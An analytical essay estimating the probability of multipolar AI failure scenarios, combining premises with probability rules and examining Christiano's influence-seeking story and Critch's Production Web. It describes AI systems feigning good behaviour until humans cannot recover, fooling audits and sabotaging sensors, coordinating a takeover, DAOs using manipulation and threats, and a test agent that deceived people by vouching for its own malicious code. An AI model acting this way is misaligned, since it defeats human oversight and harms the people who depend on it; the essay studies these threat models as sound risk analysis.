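# How likely are multipolar AI failure stories? Their premises and how to combine them

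## The four premises and the rules for combining them

Multipolar AI failure stories describe how humanity could lose control of its future to artificial intelligence without any one AI system seizing power. In the better-known story, one system becomes much more capable than everything around it, takes its creators by surprise and gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overcome all opposition. The result is a unipolar outcome, in which one AI system or group can impose its will on everybody else. In a multipolar outcome, several AI systems or AI-equipped groups hold substantial power and none can dominate the rest. Several researchers have described ways in which humans could lose everything in a multipolar outcome too, although it may be safer than a unipolar one.

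Multipolar AI failure stories appear to rest on four premises: many separate parties own powerful AI, the AI systems have goals of their own, regulation is weak, and the technology advances slowly enough to spread. Multiplying the probabilities of the four premises usually gives a small number, which is sometimes a fair estimate of the story's probability and sometimes badly off. To tell which, we need premises defined precisely enough to bet on and a little probability theory.

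### Two families of story

In an influence-seeking story, many deployed AI systems behave well while that gains them influence, then stop when humans can no longer recover control. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a well-known version in *What failure looks like* (2019). Training searches over huge numbers of candidate policies and keeps whatever scores well. Christiano worries that influence-seeking policies would score well too, because good performance is a good way to get influence. Such systems could then do useful work in companies and governments for a long time. It is enough that humans depend on so many of them that they could not recover if a large share failed together, even if no single system could beat humanity.

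In a competitive-erosion story, competition rewards replacing people with AI until people lose control, even if nobody plots against them. Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagined companies that automate their management because the ones that refuse fall behind. In his story, the automated companies end up trading mostly with each other and are too well defended for anyone to stop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from the economy to culture and the state. It argues that these institutions have served people fairly well because they needed human labour and thought, and that AI could remove that need. An AI system in this sort of story might do exactly what its owner asks and still contribute to people's loss of control.

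### What each premise claims

*Many owners* is the premise that many separate firms, states or people hold and deploy powerful AI. A thousand firms might rent the same model from one developer, who could alter or withdraw every copy, so a workable test counts only parties who can decide for themselves how to train their systems and whether to keep them running. The premise is then true if, when AI first matches human experts at nearly all cognitive work, at least five such parties exist and none has a decisive strategic advantage. Five is arbitrary, but estimating the premise's probability requires a specific threshold.

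The clause about advantage matters as much as the number of developers. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, had one American company far ahead of its rivals. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland says he now thinks a close race is more likely, and that this should have been foreseeable from the spread of computing power among companies. But he adds that a company the government favoured could probably crush competitors of nearly equal ability, so the number of strong developers could fall from one year to the next.

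*Independent goals* has two senses, which people conflate. AI systems may pursue goals that differ from their owners' goals (the first sense) or from one another's (the second). If a thousand companies deployed copies of one misaligned model, the copies' goals would differ from their owners' but not from one another's. Perfectly obedient systems belonging to rival companies would have conflicting goals only because their owners do. Goals are independent in the first sense if a substantial share of deployed systems would act against their owners' wishes given a safe opportunity, and in the second if the systems would choose different futures were the choice theirs. A probability for "independent goals" has no definite meaning unless the person giving it says which sense they mean.

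Some cases are hard to classify even when the senses are distinguished. In *AI 2027*, an American and a Chinese AI agree on a successor that pursues a mixture of their aims. Lifland told AXRP that this is technically one AI but may function like two.

*Weak regulation* is the premise that public authorities fail to restrain harmful AI development or use in time. Nearly all the difficulty in assessing it comes from the words "in time". Kulveit and colleagues describe a gap in present rules, under which employers of humans face minimum wages, safety standards and payroll contributions, while AI labour carries few equivalent costs. That gap could close within ten years. Critch's story needs a more lasting failure, but it doesn't matter how or when governments fall behind as long as they eventually do.

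If "weak regulation" just means that governments fail to prevent the catastrophe, anyone who assumes the premise has already assumed the conclusion. A usable version has to be checkable beforehand. One such version is that, when AI first matches human experts, no authority or group of authorities covering most of the world's AI computing power can order a dangerous system out of use and enforce the order.

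*Slow takeoff* is the premise that AI moves from roughly human level to far beyond it over years, leaving time for wide deployment. A common economic test is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The forum post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI can develop gradually and still fail this test, because output jumps suddenly if AI drives only a small part of the economy until late in its development. That case is a problem for multipolar stories because they need wide deployment, which may also come late.

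A test based on capabilities is easier to apply. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures the time from an "Automated Coder", an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project, to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional. Lifland gave a 30% chance that this would take under one year and a 60% chance that it would take under three. On those estimates, the probability of slow takeoff is 0.7 if slow means at least one year and 0.4 if it means at least three. In August 2026 Lifland's median was two years, with an 80th percentile of about ten.

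These are carefully considered guesses. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 43% probability of an interval under three years. Lifland raised that to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automation of hardware and of the wider economy. The interval also starts early, because an AI can write all of a company's code before it reaches human level in everything else. Both figures for slow takeoff are therefore slightly too high for the premise as worded.

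### The chain rule

Call the premises A (many owners), B (independent goals), C (weak regulation) and D (slow takeoff). The claim that all four are true is a conjunction, which is true only if every part of it is. Its probability is

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

This is the chain rule, and it holds for any four claims. "P(B given A)" is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of B assuming A is true. To illustrate the formula, we can imagine a thousand possible futures and keep only those with many owners. Among those, we keep the ones where the AI systems have independent goals, then apply the other two premises in the same way. Each factor is the share of the remaining futures that we keep at that step.

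The formula reduces to the simple product P(A) × P(B) × P(C) × P(D) when the truth of the earlier premises doesn't change the probabilities of the later ones. The two can also agree by coincidence, if one dependence raises the answer and another lowers it by the same amount. Showing that every pair of premises is independent isn't enough to justify the simple product. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed, and consider three claims: the first lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two match. Any two of these claims are independent, but the probability that all three are true is 1/4, while the simple product gives 1/8.

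An example with two premises and made-up numbers shows how far off the shortcut can be. Suppose the probability of slow takeoff is 0.5, and the probability of many owners is 0.8 if takeoff is slow and 0.4 if it is fast, because a fast takeoff gives rivals less time to catch up. The overall probability of many owners is then 0.6. The shortcut multiplies the two overall probabilities and gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The correct probability of both is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, a third higher.

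Another example pairs slow takeoff with weak regulation and assumes that governments do better when they have more time. Say the probability of weak regulation is 0.5 under a slow takeoff and 0.7 under a fast one, which again averages 0.6. Multiplying the individual probabilities gives 0.30, as before, but the correct joint probability is 0.25. The individual probabilities are the same in both cases, so estimating them more carefully could not reveal the difference.

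The premises can be taken in any order. Starting from many owners gives 0.6 × 0.667, which is again 0.40. The rule does not allow estimating each premise on its own and then multiplying the estimates as though they were conditional, which is one of the errors behind what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

### Conjunctive and correlated

A claim can be conjunctive and also have correlated parts. It is conjunctive if every part has to be true, and its parts are correlated if the truth of one changes the probability of another, upwards or downwards. Many owners and slow takeoff, in the example above, form a conjunction with correlated parts. People arguing about AI risk sometimes wrongly treat correlation between the premises as proof that the story is not a conjunction.

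A claim that requires several things to be true can still be probable. The post *ai doom is not only disjunctive* gives the example of an event with ten necessary parts, each with a probability of 0.99. If the parts are independent, the event has a probability of about 0.90.

Every vivid story combines many uncertain details, and Christiano says that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely. Lifland told AXRP that the team gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI systems have in *AI 2027*. Lifland also described a subtler version of the problem. If some wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who picks the most likely development every month will never include one, although the chance of at least one over three years is about two in three (treating the months as independent). The premises being multiplied should therefore include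 only what the catastrophe requires, not the story's other details.

### Limits that hold whatever the correlation

Good conditional probabilities are often unavailable, but the individual probabilities of the premises still limit the answer to a range. The probability that all the premises are true can be no higher than the smallest individual probability, because they can't all be true unless that premise is. For n premises, it can be no lower than the sum of the individual probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. This is because the chance that at least one premise is false can't exceed the sum of each premise's chance of being false. Subtracting that sum from 1 gives the lower limit.

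For four premises with equal probabilities the range looks like this:

| Each premise | Lowest possible | Simple product | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.9 |

With four equally likely premises, the lower limit stays at zero until each premise's probability passes 0.75, so it is no help for middling probabilities. At 0.9 each, the lower limit is 0.6. For the ten parts at 0.99, the joint probability is at least 0.90 under any correlation. The joint probability reaches the upper limit when the likelier premises are true in every future where the least likely one is. A common cause, meaning one underlying factor that makes several premises more or less likely together, moves the joint probability toward the upper limit.

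The upper limit is useful even when most of the inputs are missing. Lifland puts the probability of a takeoff lasting three years or more at 0.4. On that figure, the probability that all four premises hold is at most 0.4, however confident one is about owners, goals and regulators. If a takeoff of one year or more counts as slow, the limit rises to 0.7.

### Three probabilities that people confuse

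The joint probability of the four premises is the probability that the world has many owners, independent goals, weak regulation and a slow takeoff. Such a world could still avoid catastrophe, so the probability that the premises hold and a catastrophe follows is their joint probability multiplied by the probability of catastrophe given the premises. The total probability of catastrophe also includes routes in which at least one premise is false.

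Disputes about the probability of failure given the premises are mostly about how people would respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In these scenarios, society slides towards disaster and hardly anyone organises against it, which is not how people have usually responded to disruptive technology. If Jedlička is right, all four premises could be true and humans could still prevent the failure. The argument is historical and gives no number, so it is a reason to lower the estimate but does not show by how much. Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice and coordinate, and reply that companies would use their growing wealth to shape both policy and public opinion.

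A forecaster can easily count public resistance twice, once as a reason to doubt that regulation stays weak and again as a reason to doubt that weak regulation ends in failure. If protest works by producing laws, it should count only against the premise that regulation stays weak. Only resistance that works some other way, such as strikes or a refusal to use the systems, should lower the probability of failure given the premises. Jedlička also expects that the backlash could cause serious social conflict, which might itself be dangerous.

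The total probability of failure has to include worlds where the premises are false. Christiano writes that with a fast enough takeoff the likely failure looks more like the old picture of a single AI, with much the same problems arising inside one laboratory. Critch includes a version in which an automated economy slips out of human control within about a year, so there the takeoff is fast and the failure is multipolar anyway. These are disjunctive routes, alternative ways to the same outcome, any one of which is enough. The sum is

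P(failure) = P(premises) × P(failure given premises) + P(not all premises) × P(failure given not all premises)

In a made-up example, all four premises hold with probability 0.2, and failure follows half the time when they do, which contributes 0.10 to the total probability of failure. In the other 0.8 of cases, failure has a probability of 0.15, which contributes 0.12. The total is 0.22, and more than half of it comes from cases in which at least one premise is false.

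## Paul Christiano's story of influence-seeking AI systems

*What failure looks like* has two parts, which end in what Christiano calls "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang". In Part I, people lose their say over where society is heading because AI pursues goals that are easy to measure. In Part II, influence-seeking AI systems act against the institutions that rely on them. Part II depends on Part I to explain why so many institutions would rely on AI that nobody understands.

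### Optimising what people can measure

Christiano gives the example of an election, in which someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Helping Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help succeeded. Machine learning does best where success is easy to measure, so Christiano expects it to get better at persuading Bob much faster than at informing him. For the same reason, he expects it to get better at reducing reported crime much faster than at preventing crime.

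Companies, police forces and legislatures then use AI to pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints may suppress them. For a while people notice such failures and improve the measures. As the economy becomes more complicated, they hand that job to AI too, which again learns from whatever is easy to measure.

Part I assumes independent goals in the first sense, because the systems pursue a measure of what their owners wanted instead of the thing itself. It also assumes weak regulation, since companies learn to capture their regulators and any state that slows down sharply falls behind economically and militarily. Only the competition between states requires many owners, because a single world authority could slow down without a rival overtaking it.

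Researcher Tobias Baumann objected in a comment on the post that people already chase what they can measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that he was describing what would most likely go wrong with present methods, which mostly consist of trying many things and doing more of what works. He agreed that AI doesn't have to work this way.

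### How training could produce influence-seekers

Influence-seeking policies would score well in training, but Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would find one. One reason to worry is that many goals would give a system a reason to seek influence, while few goals match what its designers intended. One reason for reassurance is that training changes successful policies gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence.

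Christiano doubts that this protection would last. If a system becomes sophisticated while its understanding of the intended goal is still imperfect, making it slightly more influence-seeking would improve its score as much as slightly improving that understanding. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

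The story requires this premise, because systems that wanted what their owners wanted would have no reason to turn on them.

Part II requires many deployed systems, but not many owners. Christiano writes that the concern is the same whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or across an economy of interacting agents. A messy, distributed world makes matters worse by giving influence-seekers more openings, but one developer whose systems ran most of the economy could produce the same failure. Multiplying Part II's probability by the probability of many owners would therefore make the estimate too low.

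### Failed suppression and the final breakdown

Christiano calls attempts to find and suppress influence-seekers "immune systems". They work only while the suppressor understands something that the influence-seeker doesn't. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best way to get responsibility. Once AI can outthink people, the immune system has to be automated, and training may produce influence-seekers there too. Jan Kulveit, later the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested in the comments that influence-seeking might take more computation than straightforward behaviour, so penalizing computation could partly suppress it, but he didn't know whether that would work for much more capable systems.

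Some systems would fail early and visibly. An automated company, for example, might take the money and run. People would fix these problems, but Christiano points out that if they become good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to justify expensive precautions.

The story requires weak regulation only in the sense that society fails to reduce its dependence on AI while it still can. When AI first matches human experts, an authority might be strong enough to pass the test set out earlier, then lose its power some years later, once police forces and armies run on the same kind of AI. Christiano's example is that "military leaders might issue an order and find it is ignored".

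The story ends with a correlated automation failure, in which many AI systems fail together for related reasons. Once people could no longer recover from such a failure, influence-seeking systems would gain more by controlling what comes afterwards than by continuing to behave. Christiano expects a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack to trigger the failure. A few systems fail, which creates conditions that other systems never met in training, so those fail too. Frightened people also make mistakes. Afterwards, the influence-seeking systems remain and are too sophisticated to remove.

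The researcher Carl Shulman complained in the comments that this wording hid the role of force, and that a *Vox* article had interpreted the story as having no robot armies. Christiano agreed that he had understated the destruction, and said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence.

### What a faster takeoff changes

Slow takeoff is the premise that Christiano discusses most directly. A faster takeoff makes the broad deployment in his story less likely and moves the same basic problem into a laboratory, but he also says the problems are worse when progress is fast. So a slow takeoff makes this story more likely but catastrophe less likely, and a forecaster asked about "the Christiano scenario" should first find out whether the question is about this story or about catastrophe in general.

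Even his slow version may be quite fast. He told Shulman that he expected potentially catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before explosive technological change, and that Part I was misleading about this. An onlooker might see only about a year between things starting to go wrong and a robot takeover. The takeoff has to be slow enough for institutions to come to depend on AI, but the last stretch can be fast.

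Christiano's remark that any precise vision of catastrophe is highly unlikely applies to the wars and cascading failures in Part II. He then makes a much shorter claim that things probably won't go well if powerful machine learning routinely produces influence-seekers and people can't select against them. A useful estimate multiplies the probabilities of these two conditions. With made-up figures of 0.5 for the first and 0.4 for the second given the first, the probability of both is 0.2, whether the trigger is a war or a cyberattack.

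### Stacked percentiles in a 2021 story

Christiano gave a more detailed version in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In it, AI builds factories, manages investments and designs weapons in ways that people can't evaluate, so people judge the systems by results. When a system cheats, they add sensors and audits and penalise the cheating. This works for a long time. Rules make drone attacks traceable to someone who can be held responsible, and states sign treaties that evidently prevent the worst offences. But other AI systems build the sensors and run the audits, and they have all learned to ensure that nobody reports trouble. In the end, machines sabotage the sensors, seize the data centres, replace the training data with images of good news, and stop or kill anyone who interferes.

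Regulation in this story is active and works for years, but fails once nobody can check it any more. People could still shut everything down fairly late on, but no country will do so alone for fear of becoming militarily irrelevant. Having many owners therefore matters here through the rivalry between two states, the United States and China.

Christiano says that in this story alignment is harder than he expects, society is more competent and the outcome is worse. Inner alignment, where the risk is that AI systems acquire goals other than the ones their training rewards, is also a surprisingly small problem. He puts the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile "on each of those axes", so a world at least as extreme on any given axis has a probability of 0.1 to 0.2.

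If the axes were independent, a world that extreme on the first three would have a probability between 0.001 and 0.008. Counting inner alignment as a fourth axis would lower this to between 0.0001 and 0.0016. The story itself is even less likely, because it is only one of many things that could happen in such a world.

The axes aren't independent, though. If each of the first three is 0.15, multiplying them gives 0.0034. But harder alignment makes a terrible outcome more likely. If that outcome had a probability of 0.5 given hard alignment and a competent society, the answer would be 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.5, or about 0.011. A competent society makes a terrible outcome less likely. If it usually prevented such outcomes even when alignment was hard, the last factor might be 0.05 and the answer about 0.001. These figures are invented, but the two answers differ tenfold even though the percentiles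 stay the same.

None of these small numbers is an estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Christiano assumes a competent society to show how things could go wrong *even if* society did rather well. He doubts that society would be so competent, and thinks there is a likely family of stories in which everything is a mess much earlier, with widespread fraud by AI. Failure is more likely without the assumption of competence, so multiplying by the probability that society is competent would understate the danger.

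The story assumes about three years from a "kind-of-weird world" to explosive change. In 2021, Christiano called that a bit fast and guessed the transition would take between three and thirty years. He thought a much faster takeoff would be much scarier, and a much slower one would be significantly less scary because people would have time to solve the problems.

### Would the AI systems act together?

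Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised the main objection to Part II in the comments on *What failure looks like*. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another and help prevent it. Ngo compared them to heads of government. The world might not recover if every leader launched a coup at once, but this isn't likely unless the leaders have strong ways to coordinate and hold each other to their promises.

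Wei Dai, a computer scientist, replied that influential systems might still do better by breaking the rules. They might expect people to coordinate eventually and take back their lost influence, or they might see a chance to seize what people still owned. Dai also did not think the systems would need strong coordination. In China's warlord era, which began in 1916, many military commanders became warlords at about the same time without any grand agreement.

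A simple calculation shows where Ngo and Dai disagree. Suppose a system's present position is worth S to it, a successful takeover would be worth W, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. If the system would keep its position by staying out, joining is worthwhile only when the probability of success is above S/W. With S = 80 and W = 100, that probability must be above 0.8, which is Ngo's point about having a lot to lose. Dai's point is that the system may expect to lose its position anyway. If it sees an even chance that people will strip it of everything, S falls to 40 and the threshold falls to 0.4.

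The warlord example supports Dai only in part. China's commanders broke away as central authority was collapsing, so the example is good evidence that armed groups can break away without a pact once nobody can punish them, but weaker evidence that they would bring down a government that could still punish them. Christiano's story also needs to explain what would bring down such a government, and he uses an outside shock.

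In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to AI researchers, Christiano (2023) described how the systems might come to act together. Each system's chance of success depends on how many others join. While people are in control, each system expects the others to crush it if it rebels, so all of them behave. If each expects the rest to rebel, all of them rebel. He compared this to a revolt or a coup. A war could shift the systems from behaving to rebelling, and so could a cascade in which each failure leads more systems to believe that human control is ending. Systems might also signal to each other that it was time to rebel.

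Ngo thought coordination would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. When Dai pressed the point, Ngo said such a group would probably become able to cause a catastrophe eventually if alignment stayed unsolved, and that the doubt was mostly about whether things would go badly *in this way*. Ngo later reread the post, found it too vague about how well the systems would have to cooperate, and gave the scenario less credence. Another commenter, niplav, added that systems of different abilities would have to turn against humans at about the same time, even though each would have an incentive to move early and doing so would warn people.

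The story therefore needs goals that are independent in the first sense, but it becomes less likely as goals become more independent in the second. The systems must have goals their owners don't share, and they must also act together, or at least stop restraining each other. Copies of one misaligned model would do this more easily than a thousand systems with unrelated goals. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) provides some evidence that copies can cooperate. It reported that OpenAI's internal agents were communicating and collaborating before a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Those agents all came from one developer, so the case is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would do the same.

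### Risk factors and separate problems

Wei Dai had a broader complaint, that AI risk is too disjunctive for one story to capture most of it. Dai listed five other routes to disaster:

- AI-powered propaganda drives everyone effectively insane.
- Groups of people settle space with the help of their AI and build terrible utopias.
- AI-run companies merge until one AI controls a national economy and gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
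- AI systems lock in mistaken versions of human values.
- The old story of a sudden takeover comes true because plenty of computing hardware is waiting for the last missing idea.

Christiano called two items on the list, the merging companies and the sudden takeover, *risk factors*, which make the failure he was describing worse without changing its basic outline. He called the other three *different problems*, which don't come from a failure of intent alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what people want). He wanted to keep exacerbating factors such as war or a fast takeoff separate, so that people wouldn't mistake an objection to one of them for an objection to there being any risk at all.

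Dai thought the sorting was nearly backwards. To Dai, propaganda that drives people insane looked like an extreme case of the problem with measurable goals described in Part I, and merging companies seemed like a separate problem from alignment.

Whether something is a risk factor or a different problem affects how to combine the probabilities. A risk factor raises the probability of a failure that the estimate already includes, while a different problem is another route to catastrophe and adds to the total, except where the two overlap. Putting an item in the wrong group can leave it out or count it twice. The story of the merging companies is hard to classify in any estimate of multipolar failure because it begins with many owners and ends with one AI in charge.

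Shulman described a mixed ending that doesn't fit a yes-or-no forecast. AI systems might take over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems stayed under human control, and both kinds of state might then survive. In the 2023 talk, Christiano said that almost any single element of his account could be removed and some risk would remain.

### The three-year warning of November 2026

In 2019 Christiano told Shulman that his median outcome was people solving intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. By November 2026, when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he was far more worried. *'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026, Forbes Australia) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that he put it at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By takeover he meant that AI systems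 pursue goals and run the world, and that nobody, including the American president, could stop them. This definition applies whether there is one AI system or many.

A three-year horizon weakens the premise of slow takeoff more than any other. If the takeover happens only after superintelligence arrives, a takeoff of three years or more can't finish in time unless it has already begun, though a one-year takeoff still fits. Christiano now expects a faster takeoff. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he described AI going from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.

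Other researchers disagree about the speed of takeoff. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Someone who shares Erdil's view can keep slow takeoff as a likely premise, but should also think a takeover by 2029 is less likely than Christiano does.

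AI systems will probably still have many owners in three years, but the takeover Christiano now describes doesn't depend on that. Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. A swarm of agents inside an AI company gains control of the company, copies itself out, spreads through the internet's infrastructure and overthrows the US government. This is close to the fast-takeoff version of Christiano's 2019 story. Rival developers still matter because they are one reason nobody stops. Gibbs quotes Christiano on a "race to the bottom among AI developers", and Christiano also expects an AI to play groups of people off against each other.

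Independent goals remain essential in the first sense. Ngo's objection becomes much weaker, because a swarm from one company is more likely to share an aim than the systems of a thousand firms. For evidence of misbehaviour, Christiano pointed to a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. As Field recounts it, a Claude agent posted malicious code to complete a challenge, then created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. Because the agent deceived people to finish its task, the example supports the worry about AI that games its tests more than it supports the idea of an AI that persistently seeks influence.

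The forecast depends most on the premise that regulation is weak. Its roughly even odds assume that development goes at full speed. Christiano hopes the true figure is lower because he hopes governments will slow development, but he thinks the risk would stay exceptionally high even then. He told Patel that the leading companies' security is too weak to keep their systems from leaking or being stolen, so a pause in the middle of an intelligence explosion could hand the technology to someone else. His advice in Toronto was to stop training larger models now, until developers and governments have a reliable way to slow down later.

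## Andrew Critch's Production Web

Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, wrote a story in which companies mostly go on trading, whereas Christiano's influence-seekers eventually turn on people. Critch called the network of companies the Production Web and told its story four times with different details.

Critch retells the story with changes to who acts, in what order and how fast, and claims that the outcome stays the same. These retellings are a useful test of the common objection that every added detail makes an AI catastrophe story less likely.

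### From management software to exhausted resources

The first version of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software firms use it to build management assistants that study a company's cash flow and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. It soon replaces some chief executives, and companies that keep people in charge begin to fall behind.

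Automated companies close deals faster, so they trade more and more with one another. The network grows to include materials, construction, property and utility companies, along with new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without outside input. One company develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years most of the companies have retired their human workers on generous terms.

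Up to this point people are doing well, because the companies sell them plenty of goods at very low prices. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave auditors without a paper trail. The companies are also hard to take to court, because a competition case depends mainly on showing that consumers are worse off, and consumers are getting bargains. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everybody agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then do less and less for people, and gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans, unlike machines, need to survive.

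### A process that doesn't depend on who takes part

A *robust agent-agnostic process*, or RAAP, drives this story. Critch uses the term for a process that tends towards the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. Critch adds that it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

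Competitive pressure to produce drives the Production Web. Companies that automate jobs take business from those that refuse, so if one company drops out, another takes its place. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that roles such as producer and consumer explain these outcomes better than the choices of particular firms. To predict the outcome, Gilbert would look at whether the market has monopolies or unions, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators.

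The walk to the restaurant would continue if any one walker dropped out, but not if the group decided to go home. Similarly, shutting down one AI company might achieve little, while a rule that bound all of them might work. Critch recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as building AI systems that strongly prefer not to marginalise people.

### What the four versions change

| Version | What changes | Speed |
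|---|---|---|
| 1a | Software replaces managers first and engineers later. The companies stop using banks. | Years |
| 1b | Software replaces engineers first and managers later. | Years |
| 1c | Banks automate and keep the companies as customers. Governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules. | Years |
| 1d | Trading programs that use a new digital currency start the process. | A little over a year |

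Version 1b is a small change, but it removes a factor from the calculation. If software eventually replaces both managers and engineers, the order doesn't matter, so a sceptic who gives "software replaces managers before engineers" a probability of 0.5 would be wrong to halve the estimate for the whole story.

Critch makes the same point about war. Suppose two countries deter each other with AI systems that monitor for attacks. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in the other it reports to people who have orders to retaliate. A false alarm starts a catastrophic war either way, so putting humans in the loop doesn't help much if their only information comes from the system.

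### How countries compete to regulate less

Version 1c is a harder test because governments and banks perform better in it. Some banks automate quickly enough to handle the companies' transactions, so those transactions still leave a record. Governments require regular reports on what the companies spend, how the spending relates to their objectives, and how those objectives will benefit society.

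Then some countries offer looser rules to attract the companies, and those countries' output, export revenue and supply of goods boom. Stricter countries either relax their own rules or become less important. When people later ask governments to shut the network down, officials find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

This mechanism connects two of the four premises, many owners and weak regulation. With many owners, there are many companies for countries to attract, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can expand in another. Weak regulation is then partly a result of many owners, so a forecaster who estimates the two separately and multiplies them will get too low a number. The mechanism also requires many jurisdictions, since companies under a single world regulator couldn't avoid its rules by expanding elsewhere.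 That requirement isn't one of the four premises.

Countries don't always compete by lowering standards. Critch cites policy research that found historical precedents for races to the top and to the middle. *TASRA*, Critch and Russell's (2023) classification of large-scale AI risks, describes precedents in both directions. Food companies compete fiercely, but the US Food and Drug Administration still enforces safety standards on them. Oil companies, however, have interfered with their regulators in many places, and the tobacco industry did much the same for years. The AI industry could resemble either, so 1c is good evidence that many jurisdictions *can* weaken regulation but doesn't show how often they would.

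### The Production Web in little more than a year

In version 1d, a company launches a digital currency called GasCoin and free software that negotiates deals in ordinary language on day 1. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which here are programs that do business without human managers. Dozens exist by day 60. By day 150 they have deals with almost every major company, and within six months they start building their own well-defended facilities.

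People are delighted. One DAO builds free solar-powered houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. Early in the second year, three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, each producing five new ones a day until its resources run out. Without that limit, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. The story then ends much as 1a does.

The story therefore doesn't require a slow takeoff. Multiplying by the probability of slow takeoff would leave out every future like 1d, where failure might be more likely than in slow ones. One commenter pointed out that the slow versions require people to keep missing chances to coordinate for years. People would have few such chances in a fast version.

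Version 1d is faster than 1a, but its DAOs are also more aggressive than 1a's companies. They run anonymous news sites, leak companies' secrets to push them into deals, and give homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't support regulation. When a DAO arranges for every nuclear power to give up its weapons, some of the leaders are threatened with lethal drones to get them to agree. Version 1d therefore reaches the same end as 1a partly by manipulation and threats, which makes it more like Christiano's story and more dependent on AI systems that act against people's wishes. It remains multipolar, since the three factory-building DAOs divide the planet between them to avoid a fight.

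### Would aligned companies starve their shareholders?

Several readers of the post, including Christiano and the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, objected that the companies' AI systems must be misaligned in the ordinary sense. Christiano argued that a company whose AI did what shareholders wanted would also automate fully, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as possible. But its shareholders need to eat and breathe, so he asked why its AI chief executive wouldn't warn the board about what was coming, and why it wouldn't work as hard to secure food and oxygen as to build factories.

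Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, makes a similar objection to the related idea of gradual disempowerment in *thomas larsen's shortform*. He argues that even without coordination, aligned AI systems would compete on behalf of their human principals and then give them the remaining surplus. Larsen sees three ways this could still go wrong: competition or war could consume the entire surplus, the AI systems could fail to act in people's interests, or the competition could do fatal damage early on, for example by boiling the oceans.

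Critch replied in the comments that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can weaken it. In his scenario, the AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly, and the board corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to manage with fewer, perhaps after the AI has warned that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't reach an agreement, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle. He sees this mainly as a failure of bargaining between the companies' owners, each of whom approved every step.

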